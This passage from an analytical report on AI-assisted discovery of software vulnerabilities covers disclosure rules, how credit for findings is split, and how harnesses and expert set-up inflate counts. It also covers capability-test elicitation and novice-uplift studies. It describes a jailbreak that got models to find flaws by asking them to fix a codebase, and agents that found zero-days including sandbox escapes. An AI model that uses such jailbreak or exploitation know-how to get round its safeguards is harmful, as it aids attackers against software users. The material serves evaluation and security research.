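The argument for the rule is that secrecy protects users only while nobody else is likely to find the flaw. An older estimate was that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. But in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used for many websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. If a model found a flaw for one person, it can probably find it for others.

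The rule hurts reporters, who lose the private period in which to agree a fix with the maintainers, and it hurts users if nobody else would have found the flaw soon. It is also unclear when a bug counts as "found with" a model. Heelan found his first ksmbd flaw by hand and then showed the code to o3, so that one seems to be his, but a flaw found by following up a model's vague suggestion is harder to classify. A reporter who doesn't mention the model keeps the private period, so the rule could make the public record of AI's involvement even less complete.

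Bug-bounty programmes can require proof of a flaw instead of asking whether AI was used. Lbath and colleagues list two that now require proof with each report, Google's programme for open-source software and GitHub's. Proof helps maintainers whether a person or an AI found the flaw, and it discourages people from forwarding model output without checking it. The requirement is attractive when the share of valid reports ranges from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, but nobody has measured whether it works.

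A file that crashes the program may be enough to prove a memory error. Proving that a permission check is missing can require a full test installation with several accounts, which a volunteer may not have. Reporters who rely on a model may also find that it won't help, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused to finish the attack that Provos wanted. Proof doesn't help apportion credit, since the same malicious picture would demonstrate the Larkpic flaw whether a person or a model made it.

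The Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* proposes much more disclosure. The foundation, which supports open-source projects, argues that an AI-written report is only the agent's summary and can leave out failed attempts and present guesses as facts. It therefore wants reporters to include:

- the prompt, and the model's name and version
- how much context the model received, and which version of the code it examined
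- the tools it could use
- whether anything other than the model's own reasoning confirmed the finding
- the effort, including the number of runs and retries

This would help a great deal in apportioning credit. The prompt would show whether the operator or the system had narrowed down which code to examine, and the number of runs would show whether finding the flaw took one attempt or a thousand. The list omits who chose the target and how many other reports the operator discarded, but it covers far more than the credit field does.

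The post goes too far in calling the prompt "the new reproduction step". o3 found Heelan's known flaw in 8 of 100 runs, so a maintainer who ran his prompt once would have had a 92% chance of missing it. A prompt shows where a finding came from, but a proof of concept is still the better way to check it.

Disclosing prompts is easy for someone who typed one question into a chat window, but harder for a company whose harness uses dozens of prompts, some of which it regards as trade secrets. The Eclipse Foundation says reporters shouldn't treat this information as proprietary, but it can't force them to share it. Prompts can also contain confidential material, such as an unpublished flaw that the operator used as an example. And a maintainer has no easy way to verify that the prompt in a report is the one the operator used.

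Lbath and colleagues make a more modest proposal, that CVE records should name the tool that found the flaw. This would take little extra work because the format already has a role for tools. In 2026, Chrome's median time to fix reports that named an AI system was 16 to 26 days, against 36 to 45 days for external reports in general. Reporters might worry that maintainers tired of bad AI reports will ignore anything that mentions a model, but these figures don't support that. The faster fixes may instead reflect differences in severity or in how easy the flaws were to fix.

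### One OpenSSL flaw with two finders

When two parties find the same flaw, the credits can name both without showing who was first. In its release of 7 April 2026, OpenSSL credited Anthropic with one vulnerability, which it also credited to AISLE. Fort writes that AISLE had reported the flaw and written the fix "63 days earlier". He presents the two discoveries as independent.

The 63 days in his sentence most naturally run back from the release, which would put AISLE's report on 3 February. Anthropic could then have reported the flaw a day later or two months later. If he meant 63 days before Anthropic's report, AISLE was clearly first. This is AISLE's account, and the company benefits from the comparison with Anthropic. OpenSSL's correspondence with the two companies would show the dates. A CVE record could too, because the CVE Program's format has an optional timeline in which an issuer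 can enter dated events, such as the arrival of each report.

The order of the reports to OpenSSL matters for recognition, but much less for judging the two systems. If neither company knew of the other's report when it found the flaw, each discovery is evidence of what its finder can do.

Fort counts five CVE records in the release for AISLE and one for Anthropic, including the shared flaw in both totals. Splitting the shared flaw equally gives 4.5 to 0.5, and giving it to AISLE as the first reporter gives 5 to 0. AISLE leads under all three rules, but the choice of rule could change the leader if the counts were closer.

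Fort also writes that AISLE found its three FreeBSD flaws after Anthropic had finished searching that code. He thinks Anthropic is very unlikely to have found them first, because the advisories would then have credited both companies, as OpenSSL's did. But an advisory can credit only people who have told the project about a flaw. Anthropic had thousands of findings awaiting review, and Fort accepts that it may have some that are not yet public. If one of AISLE's three flaws was among them, FreeBSD would have had no reason to name Anthropic.

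## Reading a count as evidence of what a model can do unaided

AISLE's five OpenSSL records from April 2026 are a small part of its total, which Fort puts at more than 200 CVE records, found by running widely available or open-source-derived models inside AISLE's own system. Anyone can look the records up, so the number is better evidence than a bare claim. It is direct evidence that some system, with some people, found at least 200 vulnerabilities.

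A count of zero-days does rule out the possibility that the model simply remembered the flaws. A model that reproduces a published flaw may be doing just that, which is partly why Carlini and colleagues moved from benchmarks to unknown flaws. A model can't remember a flaw that nobody has described, though it can recognise one that closely resembles a known flaw, as human researchers do.

### Two companies with 100 findings each

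Suppose two companies each spend a month searching picture libraries like Larkpic. Each announces 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, runs the comparisons below, and keeps the results of those comparisons private.

| Who searches for a month | Found at company A | Found at company B |
|---|---|---|
| The company's experts with the system | 100 | 100 |
| The same experts without it | 90 | 5 |
| The system, given only the libraries' names | 2 | 95 |
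| Novices with the system | 3 | 60 |
| Novices without it | 0 | 0 |

Companies A and B make identical announcements. Company A's experts gain 10 findings from the system, which finds almost nothing without them. Company B's experts gain 95, and the system could have done without them for most of the month.

A reader needs the third row to conclude that the model could do the work alone. Even that row describes a system, so the reader also needs to know how the model does in a simpler harness, or how another model does in the same one. The reader needs the first two rows, with the same experts working the same hours, to conclude that experts gain from the system. The last two rows matter for novices, who must do their own sorting.

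A system that can work alone may still find fewer flaws when a novice operates it. Company B's novices find 60 flaws while the unattended system finds 95, perhaps because the novices stop runs too early or throw away real reports that they don't understand. Novices also need access and money. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and the model's search of the video software FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 over several hundred runs. But a novice might do well with a model that is useless by itself, if a good harness supplies the expertise.

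### Five questions for an announced count

Companies rarely publish a table like the one above, but their answers to a few questions can partly replace it.

- Who chose the target, and how?
- What hints did the system receive about where a flaw might be, or what type it might be?
- Who built the harness, and can anyone else use it?
- Who sorted the output, and how many findings did they discard?
- Did anyone repeat the search without each of these kinds of help?

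The table applies them to three well-known counts. "Not disclosed" means that the company's account of the count leaves the question open.

| | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | XBOW on HackerOne | AISLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced count | Thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities | Nearly 1,060 reports, 130 of them fixed | More than 200 CVE records |
| Choice of target | Anthropic's researchers | XBOW, with a scoring system that ranked possible targets | AISLE's staff for FreeBSD, otherwise not disclosed |
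| Hints | A general prompt and a starting file for each agent | Not disclosed, though XBOW calls the findings "fully automated" | Not disclosed |
| Harness | Anthropic's, a simple one around Claude Code | XBOW's own, part of the agent it sells | AISLE's own, the work of security professionals |
| Sorting | A second agent, then outside firms and some Anthropic staff, who rejected 165 of the first 1,752 findings they assessed | Automatic validators, then XBOW's security team, whose number of discards is not disclosed | Automatic filters, with any work by staff not disclosed |
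| Comparison runs | An older model in much the same harness, but a run without the harness not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Anthropic's column has the fewest gaps and supports the strongest conclusion about what a model can do unaided. The search needed little security expertise once somebody had picked a project, and an older model provides a comparison, at least for writing exploits. The evidence is weakest on how the candidates were sorted, because the outside firms had not yet seen most of them.

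XBOW's count is good evidence that its agent worked on many real websites. It is much weaker evidence about the model, because readers don't know what the validators and staff removed or how another model would have done in the same agent.

AISLE's count supports a conclusion about experts working with a system, and Fort more or less draws it himself. He tells readers that they need "a good system, deep security expertise" and models that nobody can take away from them. We would have to see what those experts find without their system to know how much it helps them. The OpenSSL results are a rough substitute for that comparison, with AISLE credited for 20 of the 23 zero-days and everyone else for three. The difference is striking, but nobody knows how many hours the others spent looking.

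Fort also cites a ranking by UC Berkeley's Vulnerability Initiative, an academic project that studies the role of AI agents in finding zero-days. The ranking puts AISLE first in three of eight categories, including total confirmed vulnerabilities. It is independent of AISLE, but it uses public CVE data on agentic systems, which can't supply the information missing from AISLE's column.

### Does expert set-up inflate the result?

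Critics think that announcements like these make models look more capable than they are. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) compares Anthropic's examples to a highlight reel. Anthropic had reported that contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But the contractors saw only reports that had passed the earlier filters, so their agreement doesn't show how many false alarms the model raised. A model that raises thousands of them still needs skilled people. Anthropic later published its rejected findings, which partly answers this objection.

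Riegler and colleagues, whose small model found almost nothing without its hand-made harness, think the same confusion leads to bad policy. In June 2026 a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The US government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its researchers tested the safeguards. Riegler and colleagues see the dispute as being about what the model added to tools that people already had.

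Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which includes this comparison and rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A finding scores 0 if a public tool in an equivalent harness can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time without additional expert input.

The last condition would matter a great deal if someone applied the rule to vulnerability counts. Vidoc Security's reproduction of the FreeBSD flaw with public models shouldn't reduce that flaw's score to zero, because it started from Anthropic's published answer, which is about as much expert input as possible. A fair comparison would give the public models the whole of FreeBSD and the same budget.

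People who test models for dangerous capabilities can reasonably reply to the critics that they want to know what a determined group could do with a model, and that such a group would hire experts and build a harness. Elicitation is the testers' term for getting a model to perform as well as it can, using methods such as better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. METR's *autonomy evals guide* includes guidance on estimating a model's capabilities when there may be an elicitation gap, meaning that the testers got less out of the model than someone else could.

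METR also publishes priorities for approximating an agent's full potential, along with ways to check that a test is valid. Another METR report outlines research on how large a "safety margin" testers should add for improvements people make to an agent after the test.

Suppose testers decide that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 20 of 50 hacking tasks. It completes 10 in a plain harness, so they approve it. Another group then gets the same model to complete 25 by using a better harness. The first result was accurate for the plain harness but understated what the model could do. If the testers had known from earlier models that better harnesses typically add 15 tasks, they could have estimated 25 and withheld approval.

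Computing budgets matter in the same way. According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, standard evaluations limit how much computing an agent may use, and raising the limit changes both the agent's measured capability and how fast the best models appear to be improving. An attacker with money would pay for the larger budget, even though a critic might call it an undeserved advantage for the model.

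Riegler and colleagues themselves cite a strong example for the testers' side. AgentFlow is a program that repeatedly edits a harness to improve it. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, publicly ranked harnesses using the same model scored from 20% to 80%. When its developers ran AgentFlow on a production web browser with an open-weight model, the resulting system found ten zero-days. The browser's supplier confirmed all of them, and two let an attacker escape the sandbox. Testing that model in a poor harness would have missed these vulnerabilities.

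The search used 192 graphics processors for a week, or about 32,000 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $65,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. A serious criminal group or a government could afford that but a curious beginner probably couldn't, so the result is evidence about well-funded groups.

Both sides can be right about the facts, because the two kinds of test do different harm when they go wrong. A weak set-up in a safety test can lead to the release of a dangerous model, while a strong set-up in a product announcement can lead a customer to expect the same results without the experts. Expert set-up is a problem even in a safety test if the experts tune the harness on the tasks used for scoring, as Riegler and colleagues did with their planted flaws. A tester can avoid this by holding back some tasks until the end, as Ceka and colleagues did. Also publishing the score from a plain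 harness would let readers see how much the experts added.

### Expertise that anyone can download

A published harness changes who counts as a determined group, because a novice who installs it benefits from its builders' decisions without having to make them. Lbath and colleagues, who count the harness when they record who has access to a system, give some idea of how quickly this can happen. A system that anyone could sign up for matched the first unattended discovery at expert precision after about nine months, and an open-weight one matched it after about 14. The nine-month figure is uncertain, because leaving out a single early source could change it to anywhere from a few days to almost ten months. In October 2026, a published harness running the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro searched a production codebase, and 94.5% of its reports proved true.

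If the pattern holds, an expert-only result today is a fair hint of what the public will be able to download in a year or so, but it isn't yet evidence that novices succeed. The dates mark when someone, usually a developer or a researcher, demonstrated a result. Someone without training still has to install the harness, pay for the runs, deal with refusals and decide which reports are worth sending. The researcher who used AI to search a mature login library rejected 17 of 18 confident findings, and a novice might have sent all 18.

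### What people without security training have done

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of whether novices or experts find more unknown vulnerabilities in real software with AI than without it. The nearest evidence is an anecdote from Anthropic and several studies of hacking challenges or reverse engineering. The rise in first-time names in CVE records doesn't settle the question.

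Engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview for a remote code execution vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, and got a working exploit overnight. In one respect, this anecdote is stronger evidence than it looks. A working exploit proves that the flaw is real, so the engineers didn't need the expertise to tell true reports from false ones.

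But Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried, how many had no result the next morning, or which software they chose. These novices were also professional programmers at the company that made the model, and they had security researchers as colleagues. The anecdote shows that formal training isn't always necessary, but not how often an ordinary beginner would succeed.

The best controlled evidence comes from *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a US research institute. The researchers recruited 157 people and gave half of them access to AI models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the other half worked without AI. The tasks included finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but in challenges built to be solved. The main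 results are for whole chains of attack steps, so they don't isolate discovery.

A separate control group makes it easier to tell whether a model helped. In Meta's study *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 employees, half of them security experts, worked on one challenge for an hour with a search engine, then on a different challenge for an hour with both a search engine and the model Llama 3 405B. Practice or an easier second challenge could have made the model look more helpful than it was.

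In RAND's trial, most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical skills. The novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than it helped them finish.

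An 18-point gain can be large but uncertain. Suppose there were 40 novices in each group and AI raised the completion rate from 20% to 38%. The 95% margin of error would be about 19 points, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to a near-tripling of the rate. The trial does not rule out substantial help for novices. Safeguards also got in the way. Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

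RAND's researchers then gave the same challenges to AI agents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People using 2025 chatbots had failed the harder challenges even though they had eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only to get around hung processes.

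Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what was out of reach for novices in 2025. This is probably close to right for challenges of this kind, so the trial is a poor guide to what novices can do today. However, the researchers ran the agents themselves, and a beginner may not notice that a process has hung. In one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had made on the target. Both the model and the harness had changed since the trial, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference.

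Studies of people working with AI differ on who benefits. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) watched 24 novices and 24 experts reverse-engineer two programs, that is, work out what the programs do without their source code. Each participant had an AI assistant for only one of the programs, chosen at random. With the assistant, the novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98% and matched that of the experts. The experts gained little, and false suggestions sometimes harmed their work, particularly in identifying vulnerabilities.

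The researchers recruited novices who had already used language models for reverse engineering, so they were not beginners in the ordinary sense. Participants also read the programs without running them, so they couldn't test a suspected flaw by triggering it. The study therefore gives evidence about forming hypotheses about flaws, but hardly any about proving them.

Results from a large contest suggest the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers 1,078 teams in a competition run by Hack The Box, a company that provides hacking practice. AI agents helped experienced teams a good deal, while less-skilled teams did worse with them. Only 120 teams used agents, and Hack The Box did not assign them at random, so the weaker teams that chose AI may have differed from those that didn't. Both results could also be right, if novices gain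 more from having code explained than from trying to direct an agent.

Two smaller projects don't settle the matter. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (Schachner, 2026) follows one student with no hacking experience who used an agent framework on competition challenges, but it has no control group. *Helpful or Harmful* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned controlled experiment with and without a language model, but on repairing flaws rather than finding them.

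To run the missing study, researchers could assign novices at random to work with or without a public harness, give everyone the same real libraries for a week, and ask reviewers who don't know the groups to judge each report. If 5% of novices would find a real flaw without AI and 25% would with it, about 50 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is fewer people than RAND recruited. The researchers would have to pay the reviewers, because otherwise the libraries' maintainers would have to deal with the novices' false reports.
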